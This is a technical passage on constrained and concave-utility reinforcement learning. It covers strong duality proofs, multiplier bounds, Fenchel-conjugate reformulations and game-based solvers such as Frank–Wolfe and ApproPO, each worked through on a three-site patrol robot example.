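Let p* be the best value of the constrained problem. Any d that satisfies the constraint has L(d, μ) ≥ f(d) for every μ ≥ 0, so D(μ) ≥ p*. This is weak duality, and it holds for any f and g. Strong duality holds if D(μ*) = p* for some finite multiplier μ*.

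### A proof of strong duality

The proof uses V(u), the best value of f(d) under the relaxed constraint g(d) ≤ u. It assumes that f and g are continuous and that Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies the original constraint with slack, so its occupancy measure d̃ has g(d̃) ≤ −ξ for some ξ > 0.

1. V is concave. Let d′ be the best choice for u′ and d″ the best for u″. The polytope is convex, so it contains the average wd′ + (1 − w)d″. Because g is convex, this average satisfies the constraint at level wu′ + (1 − w)u″. Because f is concave, its value there is at least wV(u′) + (1 − w)V(u″).
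2. The polytope is compact (closed and bounded), so some occupancy measure d* attains the best value p* = V(0).
3. Slater's condition makes V finite on both sides of 0. A concave function has a supporting line with finite slope at such a point, so V(u) ≤ p* + μ*u for some number μ* and every u. The slope μ* is not negative, because relaxing a constraint never lowers the best value.
4. Any d satisfies its own constraint at level u = g(d), so f(d) ≤ V(g(d)) ≤ p* + μ*g(d). Rearranging gives L(d, μ*) ≤ p* for every d. Hence D(μ*) ≤ p*, and weak duality supplies the opposite inequality.

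The multiplier is therefore the slope of V at 0, the rate at which the best value rises as the designer relaxes the constraint. Step 4 also shows that no policy's value exceeds p* by more than μ* times its constraint violation. Applying Step 4 to d* gives μ*g(d*) = 0, so the multiplier is zero whenever the best policy satisfies the constraint with slack.

With discounting, every d in the polytope comes from a stationary policy. Maximising the Lagrangian over policies therefore gives the same D(μ) as maximising over d, even though the problem is not concave in the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses the concavity of V in this way for linear constraints, and Ying and colleagues state the result for convex constraints. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers a concave objective with linear constraints,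 which is between these two cases.

The step from d to policies fails if the designer allows only some policies. Under the linear cap of 0.6 on site 1, the best deterministic patrol that depends only on the current site earns 0.5. The dual function over these patrols still has a minimum of 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.1, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set of points as over their averages.

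For long-run averages, stationary policies from a fixed start may miss some points of the polytope. Under a stationary policy, a robot that starts at site 1 cannot spend 0.6 of its time on "stay at site 1" and 0.4 on "stay at site 2", because those fractions leave no time for moving between the sites. It can come close by leaving site 1 with probability 0.002 per step and site 2 with probability 0.003. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) shows that strong duality still holds for linear constraints if the process is weakly communicating, as the patrol is. This means that the agent can travel between any two states, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. In such a process, stationary policies reach every interior point and every corner of the polytope. Strong duality therefore also holds for a convex constraint with slack, because averaging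 a missed optimum with a strictly feasible interior point gives reachable, feasible points whose value is as near p* as desired. But there may be no stationary policy that attains p* exactly.

### How large the multiplier can be

Evaluating the Lagrangian at the slack policy bounds the multiplier. Since D(μ*) is the largest value of L(d, μ*), it is at least the value at d̃:

p* = D(μ*) ≥ f(d̃) − μ*g(d̃) ≥ f(d̃) + μ*ξ.

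Solving for the multiplier gives

μ* ≤ (p* − f(d̃)) / ξ.

With several constraints, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers, with ξ as the smallest slack, so an algorithm can search for each multiplier in a bounded interval. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) has a bound of this type for long-run averages. For finite-horizon problems with rewards between 0 and 1, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser bound, the number of time steps divided by the smallest slack, which doesn't require knowing p*.

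The entropy floor of 1 nat shows how the bound works. Here f(d) = d1 and g(d) = 1 − H(d), where H is the entropy of the site shares. To find D(μ), maximise d1 + μ(H(d) − 1) over the triangle of shares. The maximum has shares proportional to e^(1/μ), 1 and 1, and its value is

D(μ) = μ ln(e^(1/μ) + 2) − μ.

| Multiplier μ | Site 1's share at the maximum | Entropy there | D(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
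| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.666 | 0.620 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.975 | 0.551 |
| 1.118 | 0.550 | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.452 | 1.068 | 0.589 |

If the multiplier μ is too low, the robot spends too long at site 1, and if it is too high, the robot spreads its time more than the entropy floor requires. The dual function D is lowest at μ* ≈ 1.118, where the entropy is exactly 1 and D(μ*) ≈ 0.550 equals the best constrained reward. The optimal shares give the same multiplier. The ratio of site 1's share to site 2's must be e^(1/μ*), so μ* = 1/ln(0.550/0.225) ≈ 1.12.

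The uniform patrol earns 1/3 and has an entropy of ln 3, so its slack is about 0.099. The bound on the multiplier is then (0.550 − 0.333)/0.099, or about 2.2, roughly twice the true value. A designer who doesn't know p* can replace it with the largest possible reward, 1, which gives a bound of about 6.8. The uniform patrol has the most slack of any policy, but shares of (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), with a slack of only 0.069, give a tighter bound of about 1.44.

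The multiplier 1.118 means that lowering the floor by a small amount δ raises the best reward by about 1.118δ. For larger changes this is an overestimate, because V is concave. With a floor of 0.9 nats, the linear estimate is 0.662, but the robot's best reward is about 0.642.

### From a price to a reward

For a linear cap g(d) = Σ c(s, a)d(s, a) − b and a linear objective, the Lagrangian is

L(d, μ) = Σ (r(s, a) − μc(s, a)) d(s, a) + μb.

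For any fixed μ, this is an ordinary problem with reward r − μc. When g is curved, fixing μ isn't enough to define a reward, because the Lagrangian is still curved in d and the effect of one more visit to a state depends on how often the agent already visits it. In the patrol, an extra visit to site 3 adds much more entropy if the robot is rarely there.

The Fenchel conjugate removes the curve by adding a variable. For a convex g it is

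g*(v) = max over x of { v·x − g(x) },

where v·x is the inner product and x ranges over the points at which g is defined. The definition implies v·d − g*(v) ≤ g(d) for every v. The two sides are equal if v is the gradient of g at d, because v·d − g*(v) is then the tangent to g at that point. So for a continuous convex g,

g(d) = max over v of { v·d − g*(v) }.

Each v assigns a cost to every state-action pair, so standard policy evaluation can estimate the expected cost v·d. Ying and colleagues suggest using the formula to estimate g without first estimating the whole occupancy measure.

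As a function of the site shares d, the entropy floor's g has the conjugate g*(v) = ln Σ exp v(s) − 1. Adding a constant to every entry of v changes v·d and g*(v) by the same amount, so we can shift v to make v(s) = ln e(s) for some distribution e. The conjugate is then −1, and the formula becomes the maximum over e of 1 + Σ d(s) ln e(s). Each e gives one of the tangent constraints that replaced the entropy floor earlier.

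### One expression for all the dual variables

A concave objective has a mirror-image formula, f(d) = min over w of { w·d − f₊(w) }, where f₊(w) is the smallest value of w·x − f(x). Substituting both formulas into the Lagrangian gives

L(d, μ) = min over w and v of { (w − μv)·d − f₊(w) + μg*(v) }.

The expression in braces is linear in d, and for fixed w, v and μ it gives an ordinary reward problem with reward w − μv. A saddle-point problem also requires the expression to be jointly convex in the variables it is minimised over, but this expression is not, because it contains products of μ and v.

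Joint convexity in v and μ fails in the patrol example. At the uniform split, the terms that involve v and μ add up to μ(g*(v) − v·d). This sum is about 0.197 at μ = 2 and v = (0, 0, 0), and it is 0 at μ = 0 and v = (2, 0, 0). If the sum were convex, its value at the midpoint, μ = 1 and v = (1, 0, 0), would be at most the average of these two values, 0.099, but it is about 0.218.

Zahavy and colleagues solve this with the substitution ζ = μv, which treats the priced cost as a single variable. The expression becomes

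(w − ζ)·d − f₊(w) + μg*(ζ/μ).

The last term is the perspective of g*, and it is jointly convex in ζ and μ for μ > 0. The earlier proof that x ln(x/y) is convex also works here, with g* in place of u ln u. At μ = 0, the term takes its limiting value. In the example above, both endpoints now have ζ = (0, 0, 0), so their midpoint does too, and the value at the midpoint is 0.099, the average of the endpoint values.

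The expression is linear in d and jointly convex in (w, ζ, μ). Zahavy and colleagues minimise a convex f instead of maximising a concave one, so their signs are reversed and their expression is concave in the dual variables. Because the polytope is compact, a minimax theorem allows swapping the maximum over d with the minimum over the dual variables, which turns the problem into a game. With several constraints, each has its own ζ and μ, and the reward is w minus the sum of the ζs.

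The perspective term is simple for several constraints from earlier sections. In the table, d₀ is a trusted occupancy measure, τ and b are caps, and h is a floor.

| Constraint | Conjugate g*(v) | Perspective term μg*(ζ/μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear cap, c·d ≤ b | b if v = c, otherwise infinite | μb, with ζ = μc |
| Entropy floor, H(d) ≥ h | ln Σ exp v(s) − h | μ ln Σ exp(ζ(s)/μ) − μh |
| KL cap, KL(d‖d₀) ≤ τ | ln Σ d₀ exp v + τ | μ ln Σ d₀ exp(ζ/μ) + μτ |
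| Euclidean distance from d₀ at most τ | v·d₀ + τ if v has length at most 1, otherwise infinite | ζ·d₀ + μτ, with ζ of length at most μ |

The first row reduces to the familiar reward r − μc because v has only one useful value. In the last row, the multiplier limits the length of the cost vector, and the dual problem determines its direction.

### A reward that makes every policy optimal

Once the dual problem has been solved, it may seem enough to train an agent on the resulting reward. In the patrol this fails completely. The objective is linear, so w = r. At the optimal shares (0.550, 0.225, 0.225), the best v is the logarithm of the shares, about (−0.598, −1.492, −1.492). Multiplying by μ* ≈ 1.118 gives ζ ≈ (−0.669, −1.669, −1.669). The pseudo-reward r − ζ is therefore

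- 1 + 0.669 = 1.669 at site 1;
- 0 + 1.669 = 1.669 at sites 2 and 3.

Site 1 has the original reward, and the other two have a larger bonus for being visited less often. These two effects cancel exactly, so every policy earns 1.669 per step, even one with zero entropy. Adding the constant μ*g*(v) ≈ −1.118 gives 0.550, so the dual value is correct even though the reward doesn't identify the optimal policy.

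The cancellation is unavoidable here because a split inside the triangle is optimal only if the reward is constant, as the discussion of fixed rewards showed. Linear constraints can have the same effect. Under the cap of 0.6 on site 1, the multiplier is 1 and the reward r − μc is 0 at every site.

Changing the multiplier doesn't help. With the same v and a multiplier of 1, the pseudo-reward is 1.598 at site 1 and 1.492 elsewhere, so the robot stays at site 1 forever. With a multiplier of 1.2, the pseudo-reward is 1.717 at site 1 and 1.790 elsewhere, so the robot never returns to site 1. Because an ordinary reward-maximiser jumps from one extreme to the other, game-based algorithms average over many rounds.

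If g is strictly convex and μ* is positive, the dual variables still determine the optimal d, which is the gradient of g* at v = ζ/μ*. In the patrol example, exponentiating v and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives (0.550, 0.225, 0.225). This requires the whole vector v, which has one entry for each frequency that g depends on. The single number μ* is enough only for an algorithm that can maximise the curved Lagrangian directly.

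### Constraints without slack

The proof used Slater's condition only to give V a finite slope at 0. Without it, the polytope's compactness still keeps V from jumping at 0, so the infimum of D(μ) is still p*. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for deterministic dynamics with constraints on expectations. Writing an equality as two opposite inequalities rules out strict feasibility, but on a compact set the duality gap is still zero, although a finite multiplier may not exist.

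For example, raise the patrol's entropy floor to ln 3. Only the uniform split meets it, so p* = 1/3 and no policy has slack. The dual function is

D(μ) = μ ln((e^(1/μ) + 2)/3),

which is about 0.453 at μ = 1, 0.345 at μ = 10 and 0.3344 at μ = 100. It approaches 1/3 without ever reaching it. No finite price makes the robot choose the uniform split, because near that split a shift in shares costs only the square of its size in entropy. Lowering the floor by 0.01 nats gains about 0.07 in reward, and lowering it by 0.0001 still gains about 0.007.

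The multiplier and its bound grow large before the slack reaches zero. At a floor of 1.09 nats, the slack is about 0.009, the multiplier is 3.7, and the uniform policy gives a bound of 7.3 on the multiplier. An algorithm that searches up to this bound has to cover a much larger interval than at a floor of 1 nat.

A linear constraint can have an optimal multiplier even when no policy satisfies it with strict inequality. If the designer forbids site 1 with d1 ≤ 0, then p* = 0 and any μ of at least 1 gives D(μ) = 0. Writing the constraint as d1² ≤ 0 allows exactly the same policies, but no finite multiplier then attains p*, because the dual function equals 1/(4μ) for μ ≥ 1/2 and is positive for every finite μ.

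The assumptions in the literature differ in how much of this they guarantee:

| Assumption | Gap is zero | Finite multiplier | Bound on its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater's condition | Yes | Yes | (p* − f(d̃))/ξ |
| Strong duality | Assumed | Assumed | None |
| A feasible policy, all functions linear | Yes | Yes | None from feasibility alone |
| A feasible policy, convex constraint | Yes | Not always | None |

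*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) obtains its multiplier from linear-programming duality, the argument behind the third row. Wolf and colleagues make the assumption in the second row, which they point out is strictly weaker than Slater's condition because it allows some equality constraints and some feasible sets that consist only of boundary points. However, their algorithm penalises violations with a weight that must be large enough for the unknown multiplier, and the assumption gives no upper limit on that multiplier.

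Wolf and colleagues add that a feasible point is already sufficient when the constraints are linear. This needs a qualification when the objective is entropy, as in their problem. Suppose the patrol maximises the entropy of its site shares subject to the linear constraint d3 ≤ 0. The best value is ln 2, but D(μ) = ln(2 + e^(−μ)) exceeds ln 2 for every finite μ, because entropy has infinite slope where a share is zero. A feasible point is enough if it lies in the interior of the polytope or if the objective has bounded slopes. The smoothed entropy that Wolf and colleagues also analyse has bounded slopes, because it replaces ln d with ln(d + σ) for a small positive σ.

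### Continuous states

A robot's position and speed are continuous quantities, so its occupancy measure is a distribution over infinitely many states. The proof above still works if V is finite near 0 and the set of occupancy measures is convex. Compactness is then no longer needed to show that the duality gap is zero, although it helps to show that an optimal policy exists.

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for continuous processes, the set of occupancy measures is convex and closed under setwise convergence, in which the mass of every measurable set converges. Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for linear constraints, assuming compact state and action sets, bounded rewards and Slater's condition.

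Compact state sets exclude common models, such as systems with Gaussian noise, whose states are unbounded. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, drop this restriction for finite action sets. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and continuous in the state, and that the distribution of the next state changes continuously with the current state. The set of occupancy measures is then convex and weakly compact. Under Slater's condition, they prove that an optimal stationary policy and a finite multiplier exist. Their constraints are linear too. Extending the existence of an optimal policy to a convex g requires g to be lower semicontinuous, so that limits of feasible occupancy measures are feasible. The KL divergence from a fixed distribution is lower semicontinuous.

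In practice, a neural network represents the policy and can only approximate the best one. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error over an infinite run. If the network's action probabilities differ from the target policy's by at most ε in every state, measured by the sum of absolute differences, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, so an ε of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weak for long tasks unless the network is very accurate.

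### What duality gives for a non-convex constraint

If g is not convex, step 1 of the proof fails and V may not be concave. Weak duality still holds, so D(μ) is an upper bound on the best value for every μ ≥ 0. Any feasible policy gives a lower bound. For example, if a feasible policy earns 0.58 and some multiplier μ ≥ 0 has D(μ) = 0.6, the policy is within 0.02 of the best value.

The bound can also be useless. The earlier limit of 0.1 on the variance of the patrol's cost restricts site 1's share to at most about 0.113 or at least about 0.887. Adding the linear cap of 0.6 on that share rules out the upper range, so the best reward is about 0.113. But the smallest value of the dual function is 0.6, the same as with no limit on variance.

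The loss occurs because the Fenchel formula, applied to a non-convex g, returns the largest convex function that lies on or below g. The variance is zero at all three corners of the triangle, where the robot stays at one site, so this convex function is zero everywhere and the variance constraint disappears. In effect, when the robot mixes staying at site 1 with staying elsewhere, the dual problem counts only the variance of each part, which is zero, although the mixture itself has a variance of 0.24.

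## Solving the problem as a game between a policy and a reward setter

The reward that solves the dual problem can make every policy equally good, so training an agent on it does not find the right one. Zahavy and colleagues instead change the reward each round and average the resulting policies. They describe this as a game between a reward setter, which chooses a cost for every state-action pair, and a policy player, which responds with a policy that keeps the expected cost low. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used to find that policy.

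Zahavy and colleagues minimise a convex loss f(d). Leaving constraints aside for now, the Fenchel formula writes the loss as

f(d) = max over λ of L(d, λ), where L(d, λ) = λ·d − f*(λ).

For a fixed cost vector λ, minimising L over d means maximising the ordinary reward −λ. Each round k has two steps:

1. The reward setter chooses λᵏ, knowing the occupancy measures d¹, …, dᵏ⁻¹ from earlier rounds.
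2. The policy player receives the reward −λᵏ and returns a policy with occupancy measure dᵏ.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns the average d̄ of d¹, …, dᴷ. Zahavy and colleagues call it a meta-algorithm because it doesn't specify how each player chooses. They adapted it from Abernethy and Wang's *On Frank-Wolfe and Equilibrium Computation* (2017), which showed that a classical optimisation method computes the equilibrium of such a game.

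### The error is at most the sum of two regrets

A player's average regret compares its choices with the best single choice in hindsight, given what the other player did. The policy player wants L to be low and the reward setter wants it to be high, so their average regrets are

R_π = (1/K) Σ L(dᵏ, λᵏ) − min over d of (1/K) Σ L(d, λᵏ),

R_λ = max over λ of (1/K) Σ L(dᵏ, λ) − (1/K) Σ L(dᵏ, λᵏ).

The claim is that f(d̄) exceeds the smallest possible loss by at most R_π + R_λ.

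1. L is linear in d apart from a constant, so L(d̄, λ) is the average of the L(dᵏ, λ). The loss f(d̄) is therefore the maximum over λ of (1/K) Σ L(dᵏ, λ), which by definition equals (1/K) Σ L(dᵏ, λᵏ) + R_λ.
2. By the definition of R_π, this equals the minimum over d of (1/K) Σ L(d, λᵏ), plus R_π + R_λ.
3. L(d, λ) never exceeds f(d), whatever λ is. The minimum in step 2 is therefore at most the smallest value of f.

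If both average regrets shrink like 1/√K, so does the error. The proof makes no assumption about how the players choose and does not require any single policy to be good. The guarantee applies to the average, and a designer must still take the precautions described earlier when deploying it.

### Choices for the reward setter

"Follow the leader" picks the λ that would have done best over all earlier rounds. This λ maximises λ·d̄ᵏ⁻¹ − f*(λ), where d̄ᵏ⁻¹ is the average occupancy measure so far, so it equals the gradient of f at d̄ᵏ⁻¹. The reward −λ is then the pseudo-reward, the direction in which a small change in occupancy lowers the loss fastest.

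Mirror descent instead takes a small step from the previous λ in the direction that would have raised L against the last policy, with a penalty on the distance moved. A squared Euclidean penalty gives ordinary gradient steps, and a KL penalty gives multiplicative weights, which multiply each entry of λ by a factor that grows with that entry's payoff. Under standard assumptions, the average regret is of order 1/√K.

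Following the leader is usually simpler and faster, but it can fail when f has kinks. Suppose the loss in the patrol example is the largest of the three site shares, so its minimum possible value is 1/3. The gradient is then a cost of 1 at the most visited site and 0 elsewhere. A robot that starts at site 1 and breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered site goes to site 2 next. Sites 1 and 2 are now tied for most visited. If the reward setter breaks ties the same way, it puts the cost on site 1, and the robot goes to site 2 again, then back to site 1, and so on. It never visits site 3, so the loss stays near 1/2. Multiplicative weights avoid this because they put a lower cost on site 3 than on the other two as soon as the robot has visited both.

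### Choices for the policy player

A best response is an optimal policy for the current reward. A policy player that always plays a best response never has positive average regret, because it moves after seeing λᵏ. But each round requires solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem. In practice, an algorithm finds only an approximate best response, within some ε of optimal with high probability.

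An optimistic learner makes a single update per round. Zahavy and colleagues analyse UCRL2, which keeps a set of transition probabilities that are consistent with its data and follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable of them. UCRL2 normally faces a fixed, unknown reward. Here the reward changes but is known, so the transitions are the only thing to learn. For S states, A actions and rewards between −1 and 1, its average regret is of order

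D S √(A ln(K/δ)/K)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps that the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route.

Several known methods turn out to be pairs of these choices, according to Zahavy and colleagues:

| Loss | Reward setter | Policy player | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from an expert | Follow the leader | Best response | Imitation |
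| Negative entropy | Follow the leader | Best response | Exploration without reward |
| KL divergence from an expert | Follow the leader | Single updates | GAIL |
| Linear reward with linear caps | Mirror descent | Single updates | Constrained MDPs |
| Distance from a convex set | Mirror descent | Best response | ApproPO, described below |

For practical problems, they recommend using the gradient for the reward setter and a learning algorithm that already performs well in the domain for the policy player. Their experiments are a proof of concept on simple gridworlds, with a basic agent and no tuning.

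### Frank–Wolfe on the patrol

When the reward setter follows the leader and the policy player gives a best response, the meta-algorithm is the Frank–Wolfe method from 1956. That method minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set. It computes the gradient at the current point, finds the point of the set that does best against that gradient, and moves part of the way there. With equal weights on all rounds, the move is

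d̄ᵏ = (1 − 1/k) d̄ᵏ⁻¹ + (1/k) dᵏ.

Every d̄ᵏ is an average of occupancy measures, so the method never leaves the polytope and never has to project back onto it.

In the patrol example, let f be the squared distance between the site shares and the uniform split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The reward at each site is then 2(1/3 − its share so far). In each round the robot goes to one site and stays there. In round 1 there is no history, so every reward is 0, and the robot picks site 1.

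| Round | Rewards at sites 1, 2, 3 | Robot's site | Average shares | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2/3 |
| 2 | −4/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/6 |
| 3 | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1/24 |

The error rises in round 4 because the gradient is zero at the optimum. Every site then gives the same reward, so staying at site 1 is as good a response as any, and equal weighting gives that response a quarter of the weight in the average. Later increases are smaller, since the error in round k is 2/(3k²), except in every third round, when it is zero.

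A designer can avoid the rise by choosing each move's size to minimise the loss. Here, that gives the fourth policy a weight of zero. A stronger variant, fully corrective Frank–Wolfe, chooses new weights for all the policies found so far. On a polytope, its error falls geometrically if f is smooth and strongly convex.

The regret bound is loose on this example. After four rounds the policy player's regret is 0 and the reward setter's is 7/12, while the actual error is 1/24. A direct argument shows how fast the method must converge. Suppose the gradient of f changes by at most β times the distance moved. Giving weight 1/k to a new policy changes the loss by at most what the gradient predicts plus β/k², because two occupancy measures are never more than √2 apart. The gradient predicts a drop of at least 1/k of the current error, since the best response does at least as well against the gradient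 as the true optimum would. If eₖ is the error after round k, then

k·eₖ ≤ (k − 1)·eₖ₋₁ + β/k.

Adding this up over K rounds gives an error of order β ln(K)/K. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021) removes the logarithm by giving round k a weight proportional to k, so later policies count for more. This improves the worst-case bound, but on the patrol example the errors are 2/3, 2/9, 1/18 and 7/150, no better than with equal weights in any of the four rounds.

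Entropy does not meet the smoothness condition, because its slope is infinite where a share is zero. After round 1, an entropy-maximising robot would receive infinite reward for visiting site 2. The usual remedy is to smooth the entropy slightly, as Hazan and colleagues do in their analysis of maximum-entropy exploration.

### The mean-field reading

The problem can also be interpreted as a game without an adversary. In *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) treat it as a mean-field game, in which a very large crowd of identical agents each receive a reward that depends on how the crowd spreads out. If the reward is the gradient of a concave utility F at the crowd's occupancy measure d, then d maximises F exactly when no agent can gain by deviating alone, which makes d a Nash equilibrium. This is because a point d maximises a concave F over a convex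 set exactly when ∇F(d)·(d′ − d) ≤ 0 for every other point d′ of the set. In the patrol example, a site gives less reward as it gets more crowded, and at the uniform split no robot can gain by moving. The robots are then indifferent between sites, which is why a single optimal reward is useless for training, but in the mean-field game this indifference is the condition for equilibrium.

A policy's exploitability is the most an agent can gain by deviating from it alone. Because F is concave, F(d) is below its maximum by at most this amount, so a designer can use exploitability to decide when to stop without knowing the maximum. At (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the patrol, the exploitability is 1, while the true shortfall is 1/6. Fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of the crowd's past behaviour, is again Frank–Wolfe, and Geist and colleagues used this to derive a convergence rate for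 it. In their experiments, a mirror-descent method from the mean-field literature converged much faster. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* proves a rate of order 1/√K for a later mirror-descent method. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) uses the equivalence to infer which crowd-dependent rewards would explain observed behaviour.

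### How many samples the game needs

Zahavy and colleagues bound the number of environment steps needed to bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. The table omits logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the process.

| Policy player | Reward setter's average regret | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 1/K | 1/(ε³δ³) |
| Approximate best response | 1/√K | 1/(ε⁴δ⁴) |
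| UCRL2 | 1/√K | 1/(ε²δ²) |

The game needs about 1/(εδ) rounds, and round k requires solving its problem to accuracy 1/k, which takes about k² samples. Summing k² over the rounds gives the first row's bound, which grows as the cube of the number of rounds. UCRL2 needs fewer samples because it doesn't fully solve the problem in any round, and it needs only the weaker assumption about the reward setter.

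All three bounds assume an oracle that gives the reward setter the policies' occupancy measures, which it needs to compute the gradient of f at d̄. In practice, it must estimate them. If it collects fresh samples for every policy, the total number of samples is again of order 1/ε³, as in the earlier analysis by Hazan and colleagues. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old samples to estimate the transition probabilities would restore 1/ε², but don't prove it. So the optimistic learner's advantage is not yet established for an algorithm that also estimates the occupancy measures.

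The dependence on δ is also poor. For δ = 0.01, the factor 1/δ² is 10,000, whereas ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. The 1/δ² factor looks like an artefact of the proof, which converts the regret bound into an expected error and then applies Markov's inequality. UCRL2's regret bound already holds with probability 1 − δ. Using it directly in the regret sum makes the sample count grow only logarithmically in 1/δ, as long as the oracle's regret bound always holds.

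### Adding constraints with a multiplier

With a constraint g(d) ≤ 0, the reward setter also controls the multiplier μ and a priced cost vector ζ. For a robot that maximises a linear reward r, the game's payoff is

−r·d + ζ·d − μg*(ζ/μ),

and the policy player receives the reward r − ζ. From the robot's side nothing has changed, so every policy player described above still works. The reward setter can run mirror descent on ζ and μ together, because the payoff is jointly concave in them.

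Following the leader no longer works without a change, because the best multiplier in hindsight is infinite if the average d̄ violates the constraint at all and zero if d̄ has slack. Capping the multiplier at M keeps it finite. The largest value of μg(d) for μ between 0 and M is M·max(g(d), 0), so the capped game minimises the loss plus M times the violation.

The regret sum then controls both reward and violation. Let ε = R_π + R_λ, and let μ* be the optimal multiplier. The reward of d̄ is at most ε below the constrained optimum. It can exceed the optimum by at most μ* times the violation, as shown in the proof of strong duality. Combining the two gives

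violation ≤ ε/(M − μ*), for M > μ*.

For the patrol with an entropy floor of 1 nat, μ* is about 1.118, and the slack of the uniform patrol gives an upper bound on μ* of about 2.2. Setting M to twice that bound, 4.4, limits the violation to about 0.3ε nats. A higher cap lowers this limit for a given ε, but it also allows larger costs, which increase the players' regrets. Even with a cap, following the leader tends to make the multiplier jump between 0 and M, so mirror descent, which changes it gradually, is the safer choice.

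### Three players

Zahavy and colleagues also suggest splitting the reward setter into two players, one choosing ζ and the other μ. They note that the multiplier player's algorithm would need some restrictions, and leave the regret analysis to others.

The patrol shows that low regret for each of the three players is not enough. Suppose ζ and μ both start at zero and the robot stays at site 1, which violates the entropy floor by a full nat. The terms that involve the constraint are

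ζ·d − μ ln Σ exp(ζ(s)/μ) + μ.

If only μ moves, the terms in ζ and μ become μ(1 − ln 3), which is negative. If only ζ moves, they become ζ·d minus the largest entry of ζ, which is never positive. Neither the ζ player nor the μ player can gain by moving alone, and the robot already earns the highest possible reward. All three players therefore have zero regret in every round, yet the violation never shrinks, because reducing it would require ζ and μ to move together.

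One way out is to let the second player choose the unpriced vector v, where ζ = μv, and to score it as if the price were always 1. It then has a reason to find the tangent that best represents the constraint even while μ is zero. With a cap M on the multiplier, the earlier proof goes through with one more step. The price player's regret R_μ bounds the cost of replacing the prices it chose by any fixed price up to M. The tangent player's regret R_v, counted as zero if it is negative, then bounds the cost of replacing its vectors by any fixed v. The total error is at most

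R_π + R_μ + M·R_v.

In the entropy example, the tangent player can use the logarithm of the average shares so far, smoothed where a share is zero.

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) has since bounded the regrets of separate players in a different setting, where the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. One player's regret bound falls like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of recorded samples. The constraints are linear, so the algorithm does not have to choose a tangent and a Lagrange multiplier at the same time.

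### ApproPO: steering the average into a set

Miryoosefi and colleagues avoid the unbounded multiplier by changing the problem. Their algorithm, ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization), searches for a mixture of policies whose expected measurement vector z̄ lies in a convex set C, or as close to C as possible if no mixture reaches it.

The name refers to a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about repeated games in which the payoff is a vector. A player wants the average payoff to approach a convex set, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that this is possible if, for every half-space containing the set, the player has a strategy that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space. This reduces a problem about a set to a series of easier problems, each about a single direction, which in ApproPO is a reward.

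Suppose first that C is a cone, a set that contains every sum and every non-negative multiple of its members. Its polar cone C° consists of the vectors λ with λ·x ≤ 0 for every x in C. The distance from a point x to C is then

dist(x, C) = max of λ·x over all λ in C° of length at most 1.

For x outside C, the maximiser is the unit vector that points from the nearest point of C towards x. Because λ can't be longer than 1, no price grows without limit. Each round of ApproPO goes as follows:

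1. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on the reward −λ·z, where z is the measurement vector at each step.
2. The algorithm runs the policy and estimates its total discounted measurements ẑ.
3. It moves λ a small step in the direction of ẑ and projects the result back onto the allowed vectors.

The projection in step 3 requires only a method for finding the nearest point in C. Subtracting that point from the vector being projected gives the projection onto the polar cone, and dividing the result by its length, if that exceeds 1, completes the step. For example, if the rover in the experiment hits too many rocks, the entry of λ for rocks rises, and the next policy receives a larger penalty for hitting them.

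### From a convex set to a cone

Most constraint sets are not cones. For example, "Site 1's share is at most 0.6" describes the interval from 0 to 0.6. To get a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues add a coordinate with a fixed value κ > 0 to every point of C and take all non-negative multiples of the resulting points. The agent gets an extra measurement of (1 − γ)κ at every step, so the discounted total of that measurement is always κ.

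Distances to the cone are shorter than distances to C, but not by much if κ is large. If the designer chooses a tolerance δ and sets κ to the length of the longest vector in C divided by √(2δ), the distance to C is at most 1 + δ times the distance to the cone. For example, a robot that spends all its time at site 1 is 0.4 away from the interval. Its distance to the cone is 0.283 when κ = 0.6, and 0.396 when δ = 0.01, which makes κ about 4.24.

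### The convergence bound

Let B be the largest possible length of the measurement vector in one step. Let ε₀ be the amount by which the learning algorithm may fall short of the best reward, and ε₁ the error in estimating the measurements. After T rounds on a cone, the mixture of all T policies satisfies

dist(z̄, C) ≤ smallest possible distance + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

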